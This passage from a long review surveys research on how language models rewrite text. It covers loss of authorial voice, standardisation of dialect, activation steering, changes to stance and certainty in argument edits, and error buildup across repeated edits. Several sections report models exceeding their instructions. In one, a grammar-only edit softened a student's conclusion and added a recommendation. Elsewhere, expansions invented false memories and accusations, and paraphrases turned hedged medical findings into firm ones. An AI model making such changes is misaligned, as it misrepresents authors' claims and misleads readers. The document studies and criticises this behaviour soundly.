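GPT-5.4 and Claude switched from removing contractions to adding a few. An average change near zero can result from additions and removals cancelling out, so it doesn't establish that the models left contractions alone. An author who never writes "don't" also loses some of their voice if the model adds it.

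Among the storytelling features, the voice-preserving prompt almost eliminated the loss of action and perception clauses and reduced the growth in abstract nouns by 76%. It reduced the effect on words like "because" by only 17% and the effect on phrases of hindsight by a third.

Van Nuenen suggests that this kind of prompt is better at limiting what a model adds than at preserving what it removes. That fits emotion words and pronouns, but not contractions, which the models had been removing, or varied vocabulary, which they kept adding. Perhaps the models associate "voice" with chattiness and feeling, and not with how often a person writes "I" or "the". This is a guess, but it would explain why the least noticeable habits were the least protected.

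When van Nuenen asked Claude to preserve voice, its versions of the stories were more alike than under the ordinary "improve" prompt. They varied less than the originals in 95% of 58 stylistic features, up from 78%. GPT-5.4 showed no such increase, and Gemini showed only a slight one.

In one example, the author noticed that a stranger in an online group had changed their name to "disgusting trash", got worried, and messaged them to ask if they were okay. Claude's version adds "Something inside me shifted" and a meditation on small, unplanned kindness. Claude seems to have understood "voice" as a request for expressive prose, and it replaced the author's ordinary way of telling the story with a stock literary one.

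### Can people edit their own voice back in?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can edit a model's prose to sound like their own. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses. The 81 participants chose writing tasks such as wedding vows, apology letters and eulogies, and completed some of them unaided. For the rest, participants supplied details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and participants edited it until it sounded like them.

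The researchers compared styles with an embedding model trained to assign similar numbers to texts by the same author. To check the model, they used it to match one unaided text by a participant to that person's other text among 81 candidates. It ranked the right text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, so it detects something real about personal style but often misidentifies the author.

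Editing helped modestly. On the tasks where participants said style mattered most, it raised the drafts' similarity to the participants' own unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. A participant's edited drafts were still much closer to model-written text, and also closer to other participants' edited drafts, than to that participant's unaided writing.

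The participants, however, rated their edited drafts as just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone. These ratings correlated only weakly with the measurements (0.24). For such writing in future, 58 participants said they would prefer to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use a draft unedited.

Two of the texts show how much the editing varied. One writer, editing an apology letter, switched to British spelling, inserted "(wrongly)" into an explanation, and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The letter's measured similarity to that person's own writing rose sharply. Another changed about 9% of the words in some wedding vows, replacing "quick wit" with "love", for example, and the similarity fell slightly.

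Apparent typing errors and odd punctuation also made drafts more like their editors' own writing. Someone who edits a draft to restore their voice may therefore lose that voice again if they ask a model to tidy the text.

The gap between feeling and measurement may exist because people look for well-known signs of machine writing, such as dashes or the word "delve", and overlook the rest. It may also exist because the measure detects patterns nobody cares about. In the University of Maryland's *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler warns researchers against implying that a model knows what people sound like better than they do. That caution is right for any single text, especially when the measure is wrong about the author more than half the time. It does not account for the resemblance between different people's edited drafts. Writers can judge whether a letter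 feels like theirs, but they cannot see that dozens of strangers have written something similar.

Readers who know the writer would be the best judges, but the study had none. Participants also invented the details and never sent the letters, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real apology.

Baumler and colleagues studied drafts that a model had written first, so their participants had no earlier version to go back to. An author whose own story a model has rewritten still has the original. Copying the good changes into it is again safer than editing the model's prose, which recovers only part of a person's style.

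The researchers had also planned to find out whether people from marginalised groups need to do more of this editing, but could not because the groups were small and two style measures gave opposite results.

### African American English and the preference for standard continuations

African American English has its own consistent grammar, including double negatives such as "ain't nobody" and the habitual "be" ("he be working" means he works regularly). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses tweets rather than invented examples to measure which continuation a model prefers after a passage in the dialect. Despite its title, the study does not test what a model does when asked to edit that passage.

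REAL-AAE is a collection of 17,479 triplets, each containing an original tweet, a version in standard American English and a back-translation into African American English. The tweets came from an earlier project that had used location and other data to attribute them to African American users. Gemini 3 Flash produced both translations, the second to check that the meaning had survived the first. Three native speakers reviewed 2,000 of the triplets.

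The researchers then split the tweets and their standard versions into openings and continuations and tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After a dialect opening, the standard continuation was more predictable than the dialect one for all six models.

In a second test, the researchers asked the models directly which continuation fitted better, and the results were more mixed. After a dialect opening, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Google's Gemma 3 chose the dialect continuation 63% of the time. But on the 2,000 pairs set aside for testing remedies, Gemma chose the dialect continuation only 43% of the time. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets, but a 20-point gap is hard to explain by the choice of tweets.

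The comparison also has a problem, because Gemini wrote the standard versions and people wrote the dialect originals. Van Nuenen's results show that a language model can assign lower perplexity to another model's rewrites than to human originals, even when dialect is not involved. Some of the apparent preference for standard English could therefore be a preference for machine-written text. Comparing the standard versions with the back-translations, which Gemini also wrote, would help separate the two.

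Double negatives triggered the strongest preference for standard English in all six models. Forms placed before the verb, as in "she done finished", also had a fairly strong effect, while forms such as "we was" and the habitual "be" had a weaker one. If the models have the same preferences when editing, it makes sense for a dialect writer to check double negatives first in a rewrite.

Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of tweets also received a different sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) in standard English than in dialect, even among tweets whose label did not change after back-translation. A model that misclassifies an author's tone may be unable to preserve it, though the researchers did not test this.

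### Steering a model towards the dialect

The researchers reduced the preference with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it is running and requires no further training. It works as follows:

1. Give the model pairs of openings, one in African American English and one in standard English, and record the internal numbers at each layer.
2. Average the differences between the pairs. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is the "dialect direction" for that layer.
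3. Find the layers that matter most. The researchers scrambled the model's numbers for the dialect words, restored one layer at a time, and kept the four layers where restoring the numbers did most to bring back the dialect continuation.
4. While the model is generating text, add the dialect direction at those four layers:

new numbers = old numbers + β × w × v

Here v is the dialect direction, w gives more weight to the more important layers, and β sets the overall strength.

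When a text opened in dialect, the models chose the dialect continuation 30% to 44% of the time without steering and 50% to 66% of the time with it, a gain of 18 to 24 points for each model. Fine-tuning raised the rate by 6 to 12 points. After standard openings, the models chose the standard continuation about as often as before.

Three native speakers then compared ordinary and steered continuations of 200 dialect openings, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better match 73% of the time and the ordinary one 10%. They called the ordinary version exaggerated 35% of the time and the steered one 5%. The three were members of the research team, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with outsiders.

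Steering is a remedy for developers, because users of a commercial chatbot cannot change its internal numbers. It may also suit continuation better than editing, because pushing a model towards a dialect could make it add double negatives or other forms that the author never used, which is no more faithful than removing those the author did use.

### Direct tests of rewriting

Fewer studies have asked models to rewrite dialect texts. In 2023, Deas and colleagues had models convert African American English into mainstream English and vice versa. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that the models routinely failed to keep the meaning and tone of the dialect text. Those models are now old. Because the task required a change of dialect, only the changes to meaning and tone count as failures.

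The study that comes closest to testing an ordinary editing request covers other varieties of English. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They listed 108 expressions typical of the three non-American varieties, had five small open models make the texts "more professional & grammatically correct", and counted how many of the expressions survived.

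| Type of expression | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" → "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" → "Take necessary action" | 37.1% |

Overall, the models removed 53% of these expressions. The paper's headline figure is about 10%, but it seems to count texts that contained no such expressions as having lost none.

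Whether each loss is drift depends on the standard the writer had in mind. "Discuss about" is an error in formal British or American English, so a request for correct grammar could cover changing it. "Respected sir" is grammatical, and replacing it with "Hello" changes how the writer addresses a superior. A request for a "more professional" text doesn't justify that change in an Indian office, where the phrase may be what a professional would write.

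A prompt that asked the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%, close to the 32% in van Nuenen's study. Navneet and colleagues also marked these expressions in 200 texts and constrained the models to copy them, which reduced the loss by 47%. This suggests it would be useful for writing tools to let users lock the phrases they want to keep.

The ranking of the models is harder to interpret because Qwen3-8B lost the fewest expressions, but its output was also the least similar in meaning to the originals. Keeping more of an author's wording should normally raise similarity, so something else lowered it, perhaps added commentary or large rewrites around the surviving phrases. The study did not include large commercial models or ask speakers of these varieties whether the results still sounded like them.

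Correction can remove a writer's habitual phrases as well as regional vocabulary. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) discusses an essay by an English learner with a Hindi background who repeatedly began sentences with "As we know". A model asked only to correct the grammar removed some of these openings, although the phrase is grammatical and may reflect how South Asian schools teach people to present an argument. A style teacher might object to the repetition, but style was outside the model's task.

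A model can also influence writing without rewriting it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, and they described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions also sped up their writing less than they did the Americans'.

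Having to approve each phrase did not fully protect the writers' voices, though these changes are not drift because the writers chose to accept them. Agarwal and colleagues required participants to type at least one character between suggestions, which would have given them little time to consider whether each one sounded like them.

These studies of rewriting all cover English. REAL-AAE mentions a 2026 study by Elozeiri and colleagues that steered models towards Arabic dialects, but that study looked at generating new text rather than rewriting. The English percentages may not apply to languages where the written standard is much further from everyday speech.

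### What speakers say they want

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations. They could choose mainstream English, African American English, automatic detection, an option to switch, or no preference. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or the option to switch. Participants leaned towards mainstream English for completing their own emails, but were more willing to let the model detect and match their dialect in text messages.

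The answers about email concern what a model should write on someone's behalf, so they are not permission to standardise dialect that the person has already written. Someone may want suggestions in mainstream English for an email to a manager and still object if a spelling check replaces "ain't" in a poem. People's wish to choose for themselves is the part of the answers that applies best to rewriting.

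Other work suggests why people want that choice. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, Basoah and colleagues (2025) found that African American users felt alienated both when writing tools failed to recognise their English and when the tools tried to imitate it. But when Sandoval and colleagues gave models instructions and genuine examples, Black American annotators judged the output about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not find it mocking. Still, someone who submits a text for correction has not asked for any imitation.

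Without such examples, models may produce a caricature. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, describes an experiment by the linguist Maria Kuteeva, who asked ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. ChatGPT exaggerated the local features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is not how Nigerian academics write.

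An authentic voice can also be formal. In 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and had used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi reports that "delve into" became nearly three times as common in a large collection of news text in 2023, but that Nigerian publications were not among its heaviest users. The word is therefore poor evidence that a machine or a Nigerian wrote a text. An editing tool that deletes it to make a text sound more human may be removing the author's own wording.

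### Whether to keep, standardise or ask

The case for standardising is strongest when a non-standard form will put the author at a disadvantage, as in a job application. Some of the people who chose mainstream English for email in Sandoval's survey may have been worried about this.

But a model rarely has information about who will read the text, so the safest default is to keep the dialect form and mention it, as with the gardener's "we was". If the user asks for a particular standard, as in "make this correct for a British law firm", the model should apply it.

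A single setting could let every user choose which variety of English the model uses and how strictly it applies that variety. This would be better than asking before every edit, which would be tiresome and would burden dialect speakers in a way other users don't face.

Until tools work this way, authors can give more specific instructions than "preserve my voice". The following request names the habits that models tend to change:

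> Make this story easier to follow. Keep it in the first person, and keep my contractions, dialect and ordinary words. Do not add feelings, reflections or comparisons. Keep every reason I give. If a sentence is already clear, leave it alone.

Van Nuenen tested only a general request to preserve voice, so we don't know how much a detailed one would help. Writers can check a rewrite of their work by searching both versions for "I", "because" and a few favourite expressions, and by looking for dashes and moments of hindsight that the rewrite added. Reading both versions aloud, preferably to someone who knows how the writer talks, is also worthwhile.

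## Rewriting arguments: what happens to claims, stance and tone

An argument is easier to damage in rewriting than a personal story. A story can lose much of its author's voice and still report the same events, but an argument's conclusion may depend on a single "if", "most" or "for now". A rewrite can change the tone, the strength of each claim, and the author's stance, which is the side the author takes on a question and how firmly.

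### Eighty-six essays and five requests

Abdulhai and colleagues published the main study of this problem in March 2026 and revised it in August. They used the 86 student essays about self-driving cars whose human revisions provided the baseline described earlier. They gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and made five kinds of request.

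| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General revision | Revise the essay |
| Minimal edits | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the draft's ideas with more detail and depth |

The name "minimal edits" is misleading. The researchers describe this condition as a request for necessary corrections only, but the prompt they print contains no such limit, and the models responded by rewriting the essays. With the expert's comments, Claude's vocabulary moved further from the draft under this prompt than under the general one (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.57 against 0.48). The loss of 31% to 56% of pronouns under "minimal edits" therefore shows what these models do when told to rewrite an essay at the same length, not that they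 ignore a request to change as little as possible.

The general revisions are a fairer comparison, because the students were also free to revise as they liked.

| Feature | Students' revisions | Models' general revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% either way | −40% to −60% |
| Determiners ("the", "this") | Typically under 5% | −25% to −50% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | +57% to +90% |
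| Conjunctions such as "and" and "but" | Typically under 5% | +13% to +90% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | +37% to +54% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% | +24% to +38% |
| Words that suggest trust | Typically under 5% | +17% to +53% |

The models also changed the kind of evidence in the essays. People drew more on personal experience, while the models used more statistics and logical argument. When the researchers plotted embeddings of each draft and its revision, the students' revisions were close to their drafts and lay in various directions from them, while the models' revisions were further away and mostly in the same direction.

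All three models were small and cheap, and their developers already sold stronger ones, which may do less damage. The stronger models van Nuenen tested on personal stories also removed first-person pronouns, but only 9% of them. The two studies used different texts and counted different sets of pronouns, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that stronger models change text in the same direction, but perhaps to a lesser extent.

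### Grammar requests with and without comments on content

The study's best-known claim is that models change an essay's meaning even when asked only to fix its grammar. The strongest form of this claim concerns prompts that also contained the expert's comments on the argument. A model given both "revise this essay for grammar" and advice to develop a point has mixed instructions, and it isn't obviously wrong to act on both.

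The condition without comments is a cleaner test, and the changes there were much smaller. In one set of plots, the average shift in embeddings for grammar edits was 0.010 to 0.013 without comments, but about three times as large with them, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Judging by the scales of the word-class charts, the largest falls were around 40% with comments and around 10% without.

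Models made some unrequested changes even when asked only to correct grammar, as research on overcorrection would predict, but most of the change appeared only when the prompt also discussed content. In general revisions, comments had the opposite effect on emotional language, and models added less of it with comments than without them. Perhaps models embellish less when they have specific advice to follow.

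### A grammar edit that changed the conclusion

Abdulhai and colleagues print several grammar edits in full. In the example at the start, Claude dropped a student's "perhaps" and reversed a comparison. GPT-5-mini made a less obvious change to an essay by a student who opposed self-driving cars. The table compares the student's closing paragraph with the grammar edit.

| Student | GPT-5-mini, asked to revise for grammar |
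|---|---|
| "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" |
| "too expensive to use world- or even country-wide" | "costly implementation challenges" |
| "Time and energy is better spent improving current human-driven cars" | "For now, society would be better served by improving human-driven vehicle safety" |
| (nothing) | "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies" |

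The only grammatical error in the student's paragraph was "is" for "are". The student had rejected self-driving cars outright because of danger and cost. In the edited version, the objection is only probable and temporary, the cost is a challenge rather than a reason to give up, and there is a recommendation to continue testing, which the student never made. Both versions lean sceptical, so a judge asked only whether the essay was for or against self-driving cars would report no change.

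The researchers don't say whether this edit was made with the expert's comments, but it seems to have been. Both the edit and the student's own revision add an explanation of what hackers could do to a car, which suggests that the expert had asked for one. The comments can't easily explain the new conclusion, however, because the student kept the original conclusion word for word.

Another student was enthusiastic about self-driving cars and predicted that "traffic incidents could eventually cease". In its grammar edit, GPT-5-mini changed this to a claim that the cars could "substantially reduce the number and severity of crashes". The new claim is more sensible but weaker, and the student's own revision had again kept the original.

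Abdulhai and colleagues say the models steer essays towards support for self-driving cars. That fits the first essay but not the second, where the model made a supporter more cautious. Both edits are consistent with the model replacing strong views with moderate ones, but two essays are too few to show which description is right. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify stance in their user study, and doing the same for all 86 essays before and after revision would help settle the question.

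Looser requests produced invented facts. One student's essay began with an accident in which friends of her roommate swerved into a tree on a slippery road while driving to meet them. In its general revision, GPT-5-mini attributed the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention, though the student had mentioned alcohol and distraction only as things that affect drivers in general. When asked to expand the essay, the model had her remember the trip as "laughing, distracted, in a rush", although she had not been in the car. A model asked for more detail can add explanation and perhaps a hypothetical example, but it shouldn't add false memories or new accusations against injured people.

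### What happened when people wrote with a model

In their second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 100 native English speakers living in the United States. They wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without a model and 55 with access to one. Many of the 55 hardly used it, so the researchers divided them into heavy users, who relied on the model for much of the writing, and light users, who ignored it or consulted it for information and advice.

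Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people who had no model to write an essay that took neither side. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone, and reported about as much difficulty in writing.

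The researchers decided who had access to a model, but the participants decided how much to use it, so the comparison is weaker than the word "experiment" suggests. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely both to let a model write the essay and to end up neutral. The researchers formed the groups before analysing the results, so they couldn't choose a dividing line that suited the findings, but this doesn't make the groups alike.

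Random assignment makes this explanation partly testable, because it should have given both original groups a similar mix of people. If heavy use had attracted those who cared least about their own voice, the remaining light users should have felt more ownership of their essays than the people without a model. Their ratings were similar, which is some evidence against selection as the whole explanation for the loss of voice. The same check would work for neutrality. But the reported statistics imply only about 26 heavy users and 29 light ones, so the check could miss a moderate difference. Comparing all 55 people who had access to a model with all 45 who didn't would avoid the selection problem but dilute any effect.

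The printed conversations raise another doubt about the result on neutrality, because two heavy users asked for balanced essays. One wanted an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that it can't bring true happiness on its own. The other asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, then one that did justice to both. The first user had just read a list of ideas from the model covering several sides of the question, so the model may have influenced the request, but it didn't override an opinion the user had expressed.

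The distinction between light and heavy users was also unclear. One light user asked the model for advice on a draft, and the finished essay opens with two sentences the model suggested. Moving such people into the heavy group could make the effects look larger or smaller.

The finding about satisfaction is also uncertain, because a comparison of about 70 people could have missed a difference. Someone paid $8 for an essay on a set topic may not mind if it sounds like somebody else. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, the shorter account of the project listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports 50 participants instead of 100. If those 50 are among the later 100, the researchers had seen half of their data before they completed the study, and the significance tests may be slightly too favourable.

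Even if all the effects are real, most of this experiment concerns drafting. When a heavy user starts with no text, the model has no source text to distort. The results are relevant to people who let a model form their opinion, but the student essays are better evidence of what happens when a model rewrites an opinion someone has already written down.

### Reviews of scientific papers

In the third part of the study, which is also about drafting, Abdulhai and colleagues took 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each had one review that detection software classified as human and one that it classified as entirely machine-written. Scores averaged 4.43 out of 10 in the machine-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, or 7%, although the researchers describe it as 10% in one place and a full point in another. The machine-written reviews criticised a paper's clarity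 58% less often and praised its reproducibility more than twice as often.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Someone who hands a review to a model may already have been a more lenient or less attentive reader. Without the reviewers' own notes, nobody can tell whether the models changed the reviewers' judgements or supplied judgements the reviewers had never formed.

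### Shorter arguments, and the disagreement about tone

Huber and Niklaus had tested older open models on some of the same essays in September 2025. They treated the students' three successive drafts as separate collections and added 402 other student essays and 89 very short arguments, the latter in both English and German. Their detailed results are for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which was given three examples of real revisions before it improved each text. Polarity in the table is a sentiment score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

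| Texts | Average length before (characters) | Average length after | Change in polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 3,128 | 2,348 | −11% |
| Second drafts | 3,464 | 2,512 | +1% |
| Third drafts | 4,075 | 2,551 | +41% |
| Other student essays | 1,920 | 1,830 | −11%, leaving out one extreme case |
| Very short arguments | 472 | 662 | −36% (English) |

The students' drafts grew by nearly 1,000 characters between the first version and the third, but Llama's rewrites of all three were about the same length. The rewritten third draft was shorter than the original first draft. Llama apparently cut or stretched the texts towards a typical essay length. The students had lengthened their drafts after expert advice, so some of what Llama cut may have been material they had added on purpose.

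A program that labels the logical relations between parts of a text found 87% fewer conditions and 54% fewer causal relations in the rewritten first drafts, though the texts were only 25% shorter. Removing a condition can broaden a claim, for example by turning "this is safe if people maintain it" into "this is safe". But the program assigns the right relation only about 58% of the time, and it may miss a condition that the model has expressed in another way. The 87% figure is therefore a good reason to check what happened to the conditions, but weak evidence of how many disappeared.

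Huber and Niklaus scored sentiment, coherence and the structure of the argument, but did not check whether the rewrites kept each claim. Their measures therefore don't support their conclusion that the texts didn't change semantically. They also noticed that Llama sometimes invented more references in texts that cited them, which changed the content. Two of the researchers, comparing texts without knowing which was which, preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time, but they were judging quality rather than fidelity to the original.

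The two studies seem to contradict each other on tone. Abdulhai and colleagues report an increase in emotional language, especially positive language. Huber and Niklaus say in one place that the models made English texts more negative and in another that they made them more neutral. "More neutral" describes their averages better, since mean polarity fell only from 0.13 to 0.11 and stayed positive. The percentage changes in their table look large because the starting scores were close to zero. In the same table, polarity rose on two of the three sets of drafts.

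Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what each team measured. Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately and found that both increased. Polarity is a net score, so these increases partly cancel out, and a text can contain more emotional words without being more positive overall.

Text length also affects these percentages, as it did for "pain" in the leaflet. If a model deletes 20 pronouns and determiners from a 100-word essay with five positive words, the share of positive words rises from 5% to 6.25%, a 25% increase, even though the model added no positive words. The models in the student-essay study cut these kinds of words. Some of the added emotion is probably real, since adjectives such as "compelling" often convey emotion, but the reported percentages are likely to overstate the increase.

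The models and prompts also differed. Llama was shown examples of students' revisions, which may have limited how much it changed, while the general revisions printed for GPT-5-mini are all longer than the drafts. Running both sets of measures on the same rewrites would show how much of the disagreement is due to the models.

### Hedges and the strength of claims

In scientific and medical writing, the strength of a claim is often the most important part of it. Belem and colleagues tested whether five models preserve that strength when they rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They asked for a simple paraphrase of every sentence, a newspaper version of the scientific ones and a plain-language version of the medical ones. The table gives the share of rewrites that a model judge rated as more or less certain than the original.

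| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 (a small version) | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. In one radiology report, the doctor gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible cause of extra space behind the breastbone. In Qwen's paraphrase, the disease was the cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might stop looking for other causes.

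Asking for a news story clearly made the models overstate findings more. Such a request allows for simpler words and a livelier opening, but not a firmer finding. Rewriting in plain language for patients need not have this effect, since four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying a radiology sentence than when paraphrasing it.

The direction of the error partly depends on the material. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they expressed uncertainty, and a hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than a flat one. The ratio may be different in text with fewer hedges, but that doesn't make the errors acceptable, because changes matter most in hedged sentences.

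Belem and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. Making a model always choose its most probable next word increased the changes in certainty, mainly by making claims firmer.

Models sometimes weaken claims instead. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rewrote claims from scientific papers, and a common fault was adding a hedge before a number, so that "30%" became "roughly 30%". This makes the claim less precise and harder to disprove. In one grammar edit, GPT-5-mini likewise changed "upwards of 33,000" deaths to "roughly 33,000". Models may tend to pull claims towards a middling strength, making tentative ones firmer and exact or extreme ones softer. That would reconcile the two findings and explain why the conclusions of the two student essays became more moderate. This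 is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by rating the strength of each claim before and after rewriting to see whether weak claims become stronger and strong ones weaker.

A claim can also become too broad while its verb stays the same. If "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment helps patients", a past result about particular people becomes a claim about patients in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for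 the models.

That study had a human baseline, which the work on certainty lacks, but it tested summaries. A summary has to leave something out, and details about the sample are easy to cut. A paraphrase as long as the original doesn't have to omit anything, so the rate for paraphrases may be lower. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. The fault is still worth looking for in any rewrite of research, but a search for "may" and "might" won't reveal it. The checker has to compare who was studied, when and under what conditions in the two versions.

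### Do the embeddings show that meaning changed?

Abdulhai and colleagues treat the movement of student essays in embedding space as evidence that the models changed the students' meaning. Van Nuenen used MiniLM, a small embedding model that Abdulhai's team also used, but read similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between personal stories and their rewrites as a sign that the content had mostly survived. Two different stories from the same source scored only 0.28.

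Van Nuenen asks whether a rewrite is closer to its source than an unrelated text is, while Abdulhai and colleagues ask whether it is further from its source than a human revision is. Both can be true, so the numbers don't conflict, and the dispute is about how to interpret them.

Similarities this high also make the rewrites sound closer to the originals than they are. As angles between embeddings, 0.84 and 0.90 are about 33 and 26 degrees, and the 0.22 for random pairs of texts is about 77 degrees. By that measure, the rewrites had moved between a third and nearly half of the way to an unrelated text. Embeddings also respond to style, so the meaning need not have changed by the same proportion.

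To plot the student essays, the researchers reduced embeddings with hundreds of dimensions to two, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts differ most. If models make every essay more formal, formality may become one of those directions. All the models' revisions would then seem to move together even if every claim survived. The shared direction is good evidence that the models have a common influence on essays, but it doesn't show whether they influence style, opinion or both.

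A small shift also doesn't mean that an author's claims stayed the same. The student who described the accident was at first wary of self-driving cars and said she wouldn't buy one. In her own revision, she argued that society should not popularise them at all and added that they would destroy jobs. That is a larger change of position than some of the model's edits made, yet the students' revisions as a group count as small shifts.

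Better evidence would come from experiments that separate style from content:

1. Ask skilled editors to rewrite some essays in the models' formal style while keeping every claim. If those versions move as far as the models' versions, and in the same direction, the movement reflects style.
2. Ask them to change only the conclusion of other essays, using as few words as possible. If the embeddings barely move, a high similarity can't show that meaning has survived.
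3. Have readers who don't know which text came first list the claims in each draft and revision, and rate the author's stance and certainty.
4. Check whether the texts that moved furthest are the ones in which readers found altered claims, after allowing for changes in style.

The third step matters most because it would answer the question about meaning without embeddings. If readers found that models had altered few claims in the essays, van Nuenen's interpretation would apply there too. If they found many more altered claims than in human edits made under the same instruction, Abdulhai and colleagues would be right about meaning, whatever the plots reflect. The earlier tests, in which reversed instructions kept very high similarity scores, already suggest the result of the second experiment. The printed examples show that models sometimes change an argument's conclusion, but we can't determine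 how often from either set of embeddings.

### How to check a rewritten argument

The most useful precaution is to separate requests about language from requests about content. An author who has comments on the argument should deal with them first, and then ask for a grammar check in a new conversation that doesn't include the comments. A request for a looser edit can name what must stay fixed:

> Make this argument clearer. Keep my conclusion exactly as firm as it is. Keep every condition, exception and number. Do not add evidence, objections or recommendations. If you think a claim is too strong or too weak, tell me separately and leave it as it is.

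Before sending the text, the author should write down the conclusion in one sentence, with the main reasons and any conditions. This takes a minute or two and makes it harder to accept a plausible replacement. The author can then check the rewrite for each item, starting with the final paragraph, where GPT-5-mini made its most serious changes to the sceptical student's essay.

Some additions deserve particular suspicion:

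- phrases that limit a claim in time, such as "for now" or "in the near term";
- a concession to the other side, or a call for balance or further research;
- a cause, statistic or reference that was not in the source text;
- a present-tense general statement where the original described one study or event.

For scientific text, a second person should compare each finding in the rewrite with the original sentence, because a fluent claim in the style of a press release is easy to accept. An author who notices that the model has made a conclusion more moderate may reasonably keep the change if they think it is better.

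## Long editing jobs and repeated rewriting

A model may edit a contract or a set of accounts dozens of times before the document is finished. Each edit starts from the previous result, so an unnoticed error in the third edit becomes part of the source text for the fourth. Errors can therefore accumulate over twenty edits and ruin the document, even if the model is accurate enough for a single request.

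### How DELEGATE-52 works

The most detailed test of this problem is DELEGATE-52, which Laban and colleagues published in April 2026. Checking a long series of edits is normally expensive, because someone has to produce the correct result of every step. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that a model can undo. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation called Hack Club, and the test on it runs as follows:

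1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one file in date order.
3. A parser extracts the entries from the original ledger and from the returned one, and scores how well they match from 0 to 100.
4. The next edit, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from the returned ledger, including any errors in it.

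A round trip is an edit followed by its inverse. A perfect model would return the original ledger every time, so its score would stay at 100. The main test has ten round trips, or 20 edits.

The benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography and weaving patterns. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each comes with five to ten reversible edits, which the researchers repeated in shuffled order to fill the ten round trips. The prompt also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model did not need, since people at work often supply more files than a task requires.

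A model could cheat by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps, and it judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of them.

### Twenty edits by nineteen models

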